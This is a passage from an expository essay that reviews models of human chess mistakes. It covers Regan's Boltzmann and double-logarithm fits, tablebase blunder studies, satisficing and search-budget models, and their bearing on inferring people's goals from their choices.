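Regan tested the Boltzmann model directly in a 2018 blog post, *London Calling*. He used Stockfish 7 to analyse the 168 official games of the London tournament of 1883, the first to use chess clocks. After he removed the most one-sided positions and a few others, 10,289 decisions remained. He then fitted three models to these decisions and compared their predictions with the moves the players made.

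For the Boltzmann model he measured losses in plain pawns and chose β so that the predicted rate of best moves matched the actual rate, 47.34 per cent. β was the model's only free parameter, so the other figures test the model. In the second model he raised the loss to a power, as in the formula for y above, and used this extra parameter to match the average loss too. The third model combined the power with a different rule for turning values into probabilities. Each cell gives the predicted figure and then the actual one.

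| Quantity | Boltzmann | With a power on the loss | Double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 47.34% / 47.34% (fitted) | 47.34% / 47.34% (fitted) | 47.34% / 47.34% (fitted) |
| Second-best move | 13.80% / 16.85% | 10.94% / 16.85% | 17.41% / 16.85% |
| Third-best move | 7.47% / 9.32% | 6.21% / 9.32% | 9.11% / 9.32% |
| Tenth-best move | 1.81% / 1.07% | 1.99% / 1.07% | 1.38% / 1.07% |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.145 / 0.270 | 0.270 / 0.270 (fitted) | 0.111 / 0.111 (fitted, scaled) |
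| Average loss of expected score | 0.0252 / 0.0289 | 0.0402 / 0.0289 | 0.0324 / 0.0325 |

The Boltzmann model fits average loss worst. It finds the best move as often as the players did, so its mistakes should also be about as large as theirs, but they are only about half as large. The gap is 61 standard deviations, when even two or three would be suspicious.

The exponential makes large errors too rare. If a loss of 0.2 pawns makes a move half as likely as the best one, a loss of 0.4 makes it a quarter as likely, and a loss of four pawns makes it about a million times less likely. Yet the masters in London made errors of four pawns or more at least 35 times. Strong players sometimes fail to see something, and when they do, the size of the loss has little effect on whether they play the move.

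The Boltzmann model also underestimates how often players chose the second- and third-best moves, and greatly overestimates how often they chose the tenth-best. A likely reason is that it gives every legal move some probability. In a quiet position with a dozen reasonable moves, those probabilities add up, but a person probably considers only a few of the moves.

Fitting β by maximum likelihood makes the Boltzmann model's average value of the choices match the observed average exactly. To raise the predicted average loss from 0.145 to 0.270 pawns, β would have to fall, and the model would then predict too few best moves. An inference program that used this method would therefore underestimate the London masters' accuracy.

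The power on the loss was meant to deal with large errors. Regan's fitted powers are usually close to one half, a square root, so a loss four times as large counts only twice as much. This corrects the predicted average loss, but a square root is also very steep near zero, so tiny losses now count for a lot. Because the second-best move is often only slightly worse than the best, its predicted rate drops to 10.94 per cent. The predicted loss of expected score, which had been 13 per cent too low, becomes 39 per cent too high. The model predicts roughly the right loss in pawns but places it in the wrong positions. Perhaps much of the players' actual loss came in games that were already decided, where it had little effect on the expected score.

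Regan's third model replaces the logarithm of the probability with the logarithm of a logarithm. If p₁ is the probability of the best move, then a move that loses δ has the probability

p = p₁^(e^((δ/s)^c)).

The idea behind the formula, which Regan calls a "monstrosity", is fairly simple. In the Boltzmann model, an inferior move's probability is a fixed fraction of the best move's, whereas Regan's formula raises the best move's probability to a fixed power. If that power is 3 and the best move has a probability of 0.5, the inferior move has a probability of 0.125 and is a quarter as likely. If the position offers many good moves and the best has a probability of only 0.2, the same inferior move has a probability of 0.008 and is one twenty-fifth as likely. Poor moves therefore become less likely relative to the best move when there are more good alternatives. Independence of irrelevant alternatives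 no longer holds, and the surplus of tenth-best moves mostly disappears.

With two parameters fitted, the model predicts nearly all the other figures closely. For losses in each of four bands between 0.01 and 1.50 pawns, the predicted rate is within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual rate. Regan reports a close match in all the tournaments he has run. Some small errors also recur, such as predicting slightly too many second-best moves and slightly too few third-best ones.

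The exception is very large errors, which the double-logarithm model predicts too often. In London, it predicted 69 errors of at least four pawns, and there were 35. Regan attributes this to positions with an obvious move, where the best move should have a probability close to 1 but the formula tends to leave the others too far above zero. With the 2011 parameters, the model predicts that a player rated 2700 with two legal moves in a level position, one of which loses three pawns, will choose the losing move about 4 per cent of the time, which is more often than any grandmaster would.

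### What the better model still gets wrong

According to Regan's teaching notes, including University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the double-logarithm model also wrongly implies that moves of equal value are equally likely and that the best move is always the most likely. The Boltzmann model implies both too.

When Rybka rated two moves as exactly tied for best, players chose the one it listed first 58 per cent of the time, according to University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)*. The players couldn't have known the order of the list. Regan's explanation is that the second move usually looks worse early in the engine's search, and people notice the same thing. He adjusted the model by hand to allow for this.

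On average, even weak players are more likely to choose better moves. In several hundred positions with at least five moves within 0.2 pawns of the best, players rated below 1550 still chose the engine's top move more often than any other. This pattern regularly fails in individual positions. A later version of Regan's model, which also uses the engine's evaluations at shallower search depths, makes an inferior move the most likely choice 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and it predicts moves better overall by two or three percentage points.

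An earlier attempt at the same extension did well on totals but went wrong on individual positions. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a fit to 26,450 positions from players rated about 2050. Over all these positions, the new model's rates for the top fifteen ranked moves were much closer to the actual rates than before. But Regan then found a common opening position where the model gave a probability of practically zero to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen. He compares the model to a box of stopped watches used to time runners. Each watch is stuck at one time, but the totals look perfect if the times in the box match the spread of the runners' times.

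The London test also compares totals, so it can't rule out the same fault in the double-logarithm model. Regan thinks the older model spreads its probabilities sensibly, and in the rook-move position it gave that move 7.5 per cent, not far from the actual 10. But it gave 10.4 per cent to another move that none of the 911 had played. In another opening position White had to recapture a pawn, and 151 of 155 players used a pawn to do it. The older model gave that move 58 per cent. Nobody recaptured with the bishop, though the engine rated that only 0.55 pawns worse. These are well-known opening positions where people play from memory, so they are a harsh test, but they show how little one can tell from an engine's values about which move looks natural.

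### How much the test settles

The Boltzmann model can reasonably be defended, since it has one parameter, its probabilities are easy to compute, and it extends easily to tasks with many steps. It also predicted that the London players would choose the best move or one of equal value 50.82 per cent of the time, close to the actual 50.55. Regan grants that the model could be adequate for a single purpose, such as testing whether a suspected cheat matches the computer's first choice too often, but he worries about "mission creep", in which people go on to use a model for purposes that nobody has checked. I think this worry clearly applies to inferring a goal. The calculation depends on the probability of every move, including the rare and terrible ones, so predicting a single rate accurately is not enough.

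The Boltzmann model's average loss is off by almost half when measured in pawns, but by only 13 per cent when measured in expected score, which is closer to what players want. The printed Boltzmann results use raw pawn losses, while the double-logarithm results use scaled ones. Even the actual loss of expected score differs between the two sets, 0.0289 against 0.0325, so they aren't quite comparable. Regan reports that no change to the fitting method or to the definition of value made the Boltzmann model's results consistent, but he doesn't print the figures for those attempts.

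Some of the misfit may come from the move values rather than the Boltzmann formula. All these fits use an engine's values, but players may choose by something closer to a move's value when humans play the rest of the game. The London data cannot separate these two sources of misfit.

Nobody else seems to have published a comparable test. Barthelemy (2025) used a two-option Boltzmann model for the chance of finding the best move, but assumed its form and took its scale from an earlier study. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) improved the prediction of human moves in chess and Go by combining estimated values with a network trained on human games, which suggests that values are informative when combined with data on what people tend to play. Regan has kept changing his model. The version in Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, has a third parameter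 and matches three totals for each rating level, but he had not yet fully calibrated it for Stockfish 18.

The most useful missing experiment is to fit the Boltzmann model to losses of expected score for players from beginner to master, using both engine values and human ones. Lichess has the game records, and Stockfish, which is free, can calculate the engine values.

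## Mistakes that depend on how hard the position is

The Boltzmann model uses only the values of the available moves, so it predicts the same error rate in any two positions whose moves have the same values. Most chess players would doubt this, because some wins are obvious and others are hard to find. Endgames covered by tablebases allow a clean test because their move values don't depend on an engine's estimates.

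### Counting the ways to go wrong

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to test whether the player's skill, the time left or the difficulty of the position best predicts a blunder. They extracted positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million games from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result under perfect play, such as by turning a win into a draw. They excluded lost positions, where no blunder is possible, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each side had three minutes for all its moves.

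Their main measure of difficulty is simple. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its *blunder potential* is b/n, the chance that someone moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues found that they could roughly reproduce the blunder rates by assuming that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, which makes the blunder rate

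b / (c × (n − b) + b).

The formula fit best with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. In a position with ten sound moves and ten blunders, it gives blunder rates of about 6 per cent for the amateurs and 1 per cent for the tournament players. With two sound moves and eighteen blunders, the rates rise to 38 and 8 per cent.

This is the Boltzmann model again, provided that every blunder in a position loses the same amount. If each loses half a point, c equals e^(β/2), and the two groups have β values of about 5.4 and 9.2. So the model already accounts for one kind of difficulty, because it gives bad moves more total probability when there are more of them.

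To compare the predictors, Anderson and colleagues assembled 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to identify the blunders. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

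Once the program had the difficulty of the position, adding ratings and time did not improve its predictions. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 if the stronger players' positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. When 720 visitors to chess forums were shown two positions and asked in which one White had blundered, they were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the program.

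Skill still matters. An 1800-rated player almost always beats a 1200-rated one, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. The comparison between skill and difficulty also depends on how much each varies in the data, and blunder potential varies enormously. When Anderson and colleagues looked at 25 common positions one at a time, which held difficulty constant, the players' ratings alone predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy.

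### Same values, different error rates

Blunder potential explains only part of a position's difficulty. Among positions with the same number of moves and the same number of possible blunders, a program could still predict with about 70 per cent accuracy whether players would blunder, by looking one move further ahead and counting how many of the opponent's replies would be mistakes. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when many of the opponent's replies would fail to punish the blunder.

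The Boltzmann model with tablebase values does little to explain this difference. Some of it could come from the size of the blunders, since losing a won game is worse than drawing it. Players may also have chosen sensibly in practical terms. A mistake that the opponent will probably overlook is harder to see, but it also does less damage on average against a human opponent.

The most direct test compares decisions made in the same position. Anderson and colleagues took positions that came up often and compared the blunder rates after each of the opponent's two most common previous moves. The legal moves and their values were identical, but the rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10 per cent of positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1 per cent. The previous move may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board. It may also have come from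 a game in which one player was already confused.

Chance explains some of the smaller differences. Anderson and colleagues required only 50 examples of each previous move, and at a blunder rate of 10 per cent, two samples of that size will often differ by 5 percentage points. A difference of 20 points would be hard to attribute to chance in any one position, but it is less surprising in a search through many positions.

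Players also seem to notice when a position is hard. When they had at least 20 seconds left, they blundered on about 4 per cent of the moves they played almost instantly and on more than 8 per cent of those that took over three seconds. Presumably they took longer because the decisions were harder, and the extra time wasn't enough to make up for the difficulty.

### When stronger players blunder more

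In some common positions, which Anderson and colleagues call *skill-anomalous*, the blunder rate rose with the player's rating. Vermont Chess News' *Data Mining Reveals the Crucial Factors That Determine When People Make Blunders* (2016) lists three of them, all with a king and pawn against a lone king. In one, White has a king on c5 and a pawn on b6, Black's king is on c8, and it is White's turn. Of White's eight legal moves, only king to c6 wins, and the other seven draw.

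In the Boltzmann model, a stronger player cannot do worse here, because the chance of a blunder always falls as β grows. Each of the seven mistakes loses half a point, so the chance of a blunder is 7 / (e^(β/2) + 7), which is about 32 per cent when β is 5.4 and 7 per cent when β is 9.2. The same problem affects any model in which greater skill simply makes a player more likely to choose the better move. An observer who relied on such a model would have to conclude that the stronger players were more content with a draw.

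Anderson and colleagues considered some simpler explanations. The players weren't giving up something now to gain more later, because in these positions the side to move could win and could not do worse than draw. Haste didn't seem to be the cause either. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only moves that took longer than the median of 0.735 seconds and that players made with at least ten seconds left, though these could still include some very quick decisions.

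They compare this to how children learn English verbs. A child first says "spoke", then learns the rule for past tenses and says "speaked", and later learns the exception. Improving chess players may likewise learn a rule about king-and-pawn endings before they learn where it fails. This is a conjecture, and the data include too few very strong players to show whether the error eventually disappears. But it suggests that skill is partly a collection of rules, some of them wrong in particular cases, which a single number cannot describe.

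### Taking the first move that looks good enough

Blunder potential describes a whole position. In *Complexity and Satisficing* (2026), the economists Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch study what happens when one particular move is hard to judge. They treat complexity as noise. When a player examines a move, their impression of its value may be too high or too low, and it varies more when the move is more complex.

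In their model, the player then *satisfices*, taking the first move that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. She examines the moves one at a time in random order and plays the first that appears to be worth at least a certain minimum, her *aspiration level*. If none does, she plays the last one she looked at. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon. Simon's illustration was a chess player who finds a forced mate and plays it without checking whether another move also mates.

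Salant and Spenkuch assume that the aspiration level lies between the average impression of a losing move and that of a winning one. Complexity then makes players less likely to accept a winning move and more likely to accept a losing one. A winning move that is easy to judge nearly always meets the level, but a complex one sometimes looks too poor. A complex losing move sometimes looks good enough when a simple one wouldn't.

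The rival theory is that players maximise. They consider at least two of the moves, perhaps all of them, form an impression of each and play the one that looks best. The Boltzmann model is similar, with the same amount of noise for every move. If players maximise, complexity can cause a winning move to be chosen more often. A move has to look exceptionally good to be chosen from among several good ones, and this happens more often when impressions of it vary widely, as they do for complex moves.

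The two theories therefore disagree about what happens to the other winning moves. Suppose moves A, B and C all win and are worth 1 each. At first they are equally easy to judge, and the player's impressions of each move's worth follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then A becomes harder to judge and its standard deviation rises to 0.4, while B and C stay the same. Each time a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 considers B or C, the chance of accepting that move is about 98 per cent, compared with only 69 per cent for A. The resulting choices are as follows.

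| Type of player | A before | A after | B and C together, before | B and C together, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 33% | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| Maximiser who considers all three | 33% | 45% | 67% | 55% |
| Boltzmann model | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

With thousands of similar decisions, these would be easy to tell apart.

### Measuring how hard a move is to judge

To run this test on real games, Salant and Spenkuch needed to measure how complex each move was. They reasoned that a move is harder to judge when more can happen after it, and they used two rough measures. *Depth* is the number of half-moves to checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. *Width* is the number of legal replies the opponent has.

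They checked both measures in an experiment with 3,966 online chess players. Each participant saw up to 25 endgame positions, each with one move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift certificates. The participants never had to say whether they would play the move, so the results don't depend on how people choose.

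An increase of one standard deviation in depth, about 14 half-moves, raised the error rate by 9 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in width raised it by only 2 points. Among participants with accounts on Lichess, the source of the game records, width had no clear effect once Salant and Spenkuch compared moves in the same position and accounted for their depth.

Other researchers have measured difficulty by how much computation an engine needs. Strittmatter and colleagues used the time an engine took to reach a fixed search depth, and *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) used the number of positions the engine had to examine. These measures work in any phase of the game, but they rate whole positions, and a position that requires a lot of computation may be easy for a person.

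Depth has a similar weakness, because people don't usually calculate all the way to checkmate. Anyone who has learned to win with a king and rook against a king knows that the position is won, whether mate is five moves away or fifteen. The experiment shows that depth tracks difficulty on average, but it must fail to do so for many individual moves.

### What 227 million choices showed

Salant and Spenkuch used rated games played on Lichess between January 2013 and August 2020. They studied endgame positions with at most six pieces in which the player had at least one winning move and at least one that didn't win. To exclude beginners, they dropped each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions. This left about 227 million choices by 237,000 players. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning, and players chose a move that didn't win about 6 per cent of the time.

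They then compared positions that had the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves and differed in the depth of only one move. When that move was a winning one and was deeper by one standard deviation (about 18 half-moves), players chose it 13.9 percentage points less often. This is a very large effect, since the average winning move had about a 17 per cent chance of being played. Losing moves became slightly more popular as they got deeper. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that players facing several winning moves chose the shallowest about 30 percentage points more often than the deepest, even though the tablebase gives all of these moves the same value.

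The decisive comparison also favoured satisficing. When one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often. This held for both depth and width. It also held when players had ten or fewer legal moves, when they had long thinking times and when none of the wins was easy to see. These are the situations where we would most expect people to compare their options carefully.

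A minority of careless players could produce such an average, so Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test for each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand choices. For more than 80 per cent of them, the data were inconsistent with maximisation at the 5 per cent significance level.

Some of the earlier version's results fit the Boltzmann model quite well. Adding a drawing move to a won position increased mistakes by about 0.8 percentage points, while adding a losing move increased them by only about 0.25. The model predicts this order because a draw is closer in value to a win than a loss is. Having more moves to choose from did not increase mistakes when the proportions of winning, drawing and losing moves stayed the same, which the model also predicts.

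The earlier version also treats skill differently from the Boltzmann model. It assumes that a player judges a move without error until its complexity exceeds the player's skill, and that only the excess produces noise. Titled players should therefore have an advantage mainly in hard positions. In the raw data, titled players made almost as many mistakes as other players when the shallowest win was under 30 half-moves deep, and clearly fewer when it was deeper. But mistakes are rare in easy positions, so there was little room for a difference there. This account of skill also cannot explain the skill-anomalous positions, because less noise should never lead to more mistakes.

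### Other explanations for the same choices

The results are strong evidence against the Boltzmann model with tablebase values. They are weaker evidence for satisficing, because several other kinds of player would behave in much the same way.

Some players may prefer to win quickly, an objection that Salant and Spenkuch anticipated. They found the same pattern when every winning move was at least 50 half-moves from mate, where few people could tell which was fastest. They also compared moves of equal depth but different width. Wins tended to come slightly sooner after the wider moves, probably because the losing side had more ways to go wrong. Anyone who wanted to win quickly should therefore have preferred the wider moves, but players chose them less often. However, this check relies on width, the measure their experiment supported less well.

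A more serious possibility is that deep wins are worth less to human players. Players who chose a winning move went on to win only 74 per cent of the time, drawing 20 per cent of these games and losing 5 per cent. If deeper wins are harder to convert, they have a lower human value, meaning the expected score when people play out the rest of the game. Suppose that moves A, B and C each have a human value of 0.9, and A's value then drops to 0.7 because its win has become harder to play. A Boltzmann player with β = 5 would choose A about 16 per cent of the time instead of 33, and would play B and C more often. Salant and Spenkuch attribute this pattern to satisficing. Their test is worth repeating with human values, which researchers can estimate from the same Lichess games.

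Players may also discount moves that they know they can't judge well. Suppose a player expects an unfamiliar move to be worth about 0.5, give or take 0.5, and combines this expectation with a noisy impression by Bayes' rule. Two moves win and are worth 1, but the player knows this only of the simpler one. If the noise in the player's impression of the other move has a standard deviation of 0.25, that move will look better than the simpler one 31 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, this falls to 16 per cent, because the player relies less on the impression and more on the expectation of 0.5. The player always picks the move that looks best, but chooses the simpler win more often as the other becomes more complex. The 2022 version excludes such players by assuming that the move with the highest raw impression is also the one the player finally rates highest.

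Finally, players may not notice complex moves. Salant and Spenkuch assume that a move's complexity does not affect the chance that a player considers it. But chess players learn to look at checks early, and a check usually leaves the opponent few replies. Moves that allow few replies might then be popular because players notice them more. Even a maximiser would choose them more often if he compared only the moves that came to mind.

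The finding about the 80 per cent rules out one kind of maximiser, for whom complexity adds noise to a move's apparent value but neither lowers that value nor makes the move easier to overlook. It seems likely that many of these players do stop at the first good move, especially since the median decision took about a second, but we can't tell from the records how many.

### A good move that people rarely choose

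The choices depend on something besides the players' goal, and for preference inference that matters more than which of these explanations is right. If players avoided deep wins, a program based on the Boltzmann model would infer that they valued those wins less. It might infer that they disliked long games, or some type of piece that tends to appear in them. But if the wins were just hard to judge, the same players would happily choose them once somebody pointed them out. The program could also make the opposite mistake and infer that players value a losing move because they play it fairly often, when its refutation may just be hard to find.

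Satisficing also changes what we can learn from a single choice. A maximiser plays B because it looked better than the other moves she considered, whereas a satisficer may play B because it looked good enough, without ever having looked at A. Her aspiration level also depends partly on what she wants, since a player who needs only a draw might accept the first safe move. An observer would therefore have to work out whether she was easily satisfied or had a different goal.

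The error model could be extended to account for complexity, but it would then need independent evidence of how hard each option is to judge. Without that evidence, the program can explain any neglected option as either difficult or unwanted, and the choices alone may fit both explanations equally well. One way to get it, used in Salant and Spenkuch's experiment, is to ask people what a move leads to without asking whether they would play it. If they misjudge a winning move that they also rarely choose, difficulty is a plausible explanation, but if they can see that it wins and still avoid it, the observer has better reason to think they want something else. In an endgame, researchers can check the answers against a tablebase. For most other choices, they would first have to decide what the right answer was.

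## Mistakes as the result of limited search

In 2008 Vladimir Kramnik lost a game of his world championship match against Viswanathan Anand after capturing on d4 with a knight. The capture loses because five moves later Black has a knight move that makes a pawn unstoppable. Anand found it and Kramnik resigned. At first sight the capture looks like a blunder for a different reason, which is that Black's queen can take the knight. A player who looks further ahead sees that White then attacks the queen and a second knight along one line and comes out a pawn ahead. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, lists Stockfish's evaluation of the capture at each search depth. The evaluation favours White from depth 9 to depth 14 and doesn't show that the move loses until depth 15.

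Kramnik may have calculated correctly but stopped too soon. If many mistakes arise this way, they depend on where a player's search ends, so a model of error should describe the search instead of adding noise to the true values of moves. This could also explain why players avoid wins that are far from mate, since they may stop searching before they see why such a move is good.

### How stopping early produces a mistake

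A game branches like a tree, and nobody can follow every branch to the end. A search program therefore stops partway, makes a quick estimate of the positions where it stopped, such as a count of the pieces, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how one more step of search can change a player's choice. Black has two candidate moves, which a quick estimate values at 2.3 and 1.8. The search then looks at White's replies to the first move and finds one that leaves Black with only 0.3. A player who stops before this second step therefore plays the first move instead of switching to the other.

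The Boltzmann model treats the first player's choice as a random error that might not recur. In the search account, the player will repeat the mistake whenever the refutation lies just beyond the depth they search.

### Fitting the goal and the search budget together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer preferences by treating mistakes as the result of limited search. Their example is an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when the path to it is easy to find. When that path is harder to find, even if it is no longer than before, the agent goes to the blue star. A perfect planner with fixed preferences would not switch, but an agent that prefers orange and looks only a few steps ahead would.

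In their model, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b) × P(a | s, R, b).

Here b is the budget, or how much the agent searches before acting, R is the reward function, and p(b) is how often agents in a given group use each budget. The budgets are called latent because the observer never sees them. The method looks for the R and p(b) that make the recorded choices most probable. If Black in the earlier example stops searching after one step 30 per cent of the time and after two steps otherwise, the model predicts the inferior move 30 per cent of the time, ignoring any other noise.

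An observer can test every search budget in a single run if the search is an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any moment and still return an answer. A 20-step search passes through the same stages as searches of 1 to 19 steps, so one run gives the predictions for all 20 budgets, whereas separate runs would take 210 steps. Limiting the budget also reduces the observer's computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) infers goals by simulating planners, and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of candidate goals, the search budget and the number of steps observed.

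Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. Each of the five agents looked a different number of steps ahead: 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The agents used the distance to each exit to estimate the value of the places they could reach, and favoured the steps that looked best. The budget model predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next steps in new situations, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between the agents.

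This shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true, since the agents were generated by the same model that Jacob and colleagues then fitted. The Boltzmann model used for comparison was also weak. Random guessing among four directions would score 25 per cent. As printed, the Boltzmann model values a step by the best exit still reachable after it and ignores distance. If an agent can turn back, every step has the same value, and the model has little basis for its predictions.

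The errors in the other 56 per cent of cases are more informative about preference inference. Because the budgets were nearly right, Jacob and colleagues suggest that these errors came entirely from the inferred values of the exits. Some must also have come from the randomness in the agents' choices. But if the suggestion is even partly right, what the agents wanted was harder to infer than how far they looked ahead, even though the error model had exactly the right form.

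### Search budgets in human chess

For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about six million Lichess moves to imitate human play and evaluate positions. They added a tree search guided by the network and used a separate set of 50,000 moves to estimate how many positions players seemed to examine in each of three rating bands (800–1000, 1400–1600 and 2000–2200).

On 12,040 new moves, imitation alone predicted 42.06 per cent correctly. A search with a fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.64 per cent, and fitting the budgets by the player's rating raised it to 44.17 per cent. The best existing alternative keeps the amount of search fixed and fits how far players trust it over their habits. It reached 43.77 per cent when grouped by the player's rating and 43.84 per cent when grouped by the opponent's.

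Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from adding any search at all. The lead of 0.40 percentage points over the rival amounts to about 48 moves, and the sampling error on each accuracy is about 0.45 points. Both models were tested on the same moves, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than the sampling error suggests, but the lead is still narrow. In the paper's third task, a game in which one person describes a colour for another to pick out, the budget model led a Boltzmann model by 0.1 points with one grouping and trailed it by 0.8 with another.

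The budgets make sense, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for the game. Jacob and colleagues think players plan for longer against strong opponents, though strong players also tend to meet strong opponents.

The researchers assumed that every chess player wanted to win, so the experiment did not infer a goal from human play. They first learned the values of positions, then fitted only the budgets. The maze experiment did infer goals, but it had no people in it.

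### The depth at which players settle

Jacob and colleagues draw a new search budget for every move from the same distribution, whatever the position. Regan had already tried something similar in his model of chess players, giving each player a habitual search depth with random variation around it. The fitting procedure found many conflicting solutions and often drifted towards a depth of zero, however skilled the players were. He came to think that depth is not mainly a property of the player, and that the position strongly influences when people stop searching.

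His graduate student Tamal Biswas found a way to measure this. Some bad moves look best in a shallow search, and only a deeper search exposes them. Biswas and Regan call the last depth at which such a move still looks best the *depth of satisficing*, which is 14 for Kramnik's capture. Satisficing here means being content with a line of analysis and ending it, which is slightly different from accepting the first good move without looking at the others. For a group of players, they average the engine's values at each depth, separately for the mistaken moves and the best moves, and find the depth where the two averages cross.

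They applied this to 1.08 million moves from tournament games played between 2010 and 2014. The crossing point rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just over 10 for the world's best players. It was also deeper on turns 9 to 25 than on turns 26 to 40, when players are often short of time. Players rated around 2700 found the best move 70 per cent of the time when its value barely changed with search depth, but only 30 per cent of the time when it looked much worse at shallow depths.

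We would expect these results if players stop searching early, but they could also have other causes. Any skill that removes obvious mistakes, including a better memory for patterns, leaves behind mistakes that take longer to expose. An engine's search depth also doesn't measure how many moves ahead a person looks.

Evidence from outside chess supports Regan's view that the problem helps to set how far ahead people plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in puzzles that required planning one to eight steps ahead. At each level, people's first plans best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. An observer who assumed that each person had a fixed search budget would underestimate how well they plan when they need to.

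### Planning depth and practice

Van Opheusden and colleagues chose a simpler game than chess to estimate planning depth more precisely. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model counts useful patterns to get a quick estimate of a position's value, builds a tree around the most promising line and drops branches that look poor. It also adds noise and overlooks some patterns at random.

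The model was fitted to 40 people individually and predicted about 41 per cent of their moves in positions held back from the fitting. Its search trees also helped to predict how long people thought (a correlation of 0.35) and where they looked (0.54). These measures provide evidence beyond the moves themselves, and they support the view that people actually carry out a search like the model's.

In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. They found the same two trends among 1,000 users of a mobile app. Planning depth therefore increases with practice, but improved attention mattered at least as much, and a lapse of attention is not the same as stopping a search early.

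In a test with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 seconds per move, estimated search depth rose with the time available, as expected, but people did not play any better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had longer, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. That explanation may be right, but a model with two adjustable sources of error can easily fit an unexpected result like this.

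The depth estimates, mostly between four and six moves, are also higher than the depths people report. This may be because the model often keeps searching when nothing it finds will change its choice. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, and researchers cannot tell from people's choices which stopping rule is right. Estimated depth increases with practice under a range of stopping rules.

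Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, reached a very different estimate for beginners. They had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each. Their model searches only one step ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. It then chooses at random, with a bias towards higher scores. It predicted people's moves better than a van Opheusden-style model that searched about five steps deep, and was the best of the models compared in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a line loses. Deeper search predicted moves about as well late in a game, when fewer moves remained.

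Practice cannot explain the whole difference between looking one step ahead and looking further, because van Opheusden's participants had estimated depths of around five from their first session. The deep model that Collins and colleagues tested also had a more sophisticated quick estimate, so their comparison did not isolate the effect of depth. Someone with a good quick estimate needs little search to find a good move, so an inferred depth is only as reliable as the estimate paired with it. Collins and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work at all for chess and Go.

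### What search adds to imitation

A program can also start from a network that imitates people and let a search adjust its predictions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* does this by rewarding moves for their value and charging a penalty for departing from human habits. For one version of the penalty, which the paper uses in the board game Diplomacy, the best compromise is

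P(a | s) ∝ h(a | s) × e^(Q(s, a)/λ),

where h is the imitation network's probability for the move, Q is the value that the search finds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all moves alike. Suppose people usually choose move A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and the search finds that B is better by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, B's probability rises to 54 per cent. With λ at 1, it rises only to 32.

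The search used for chess and Go has a slightly different penalty but the same effect. It examines 50 positions, and a setting determines how closely it keeps to habit. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents a related program, Allie, which searches longer where it predicts that a person would think longer. The table gives the share of human moves that each program predicted. The first four rows use the best of the settings tested.

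| Moves predicted | Imitation alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, players rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| Chess, Allie | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Chess, Jacob and colleagues | 42.1% | 44.2% |

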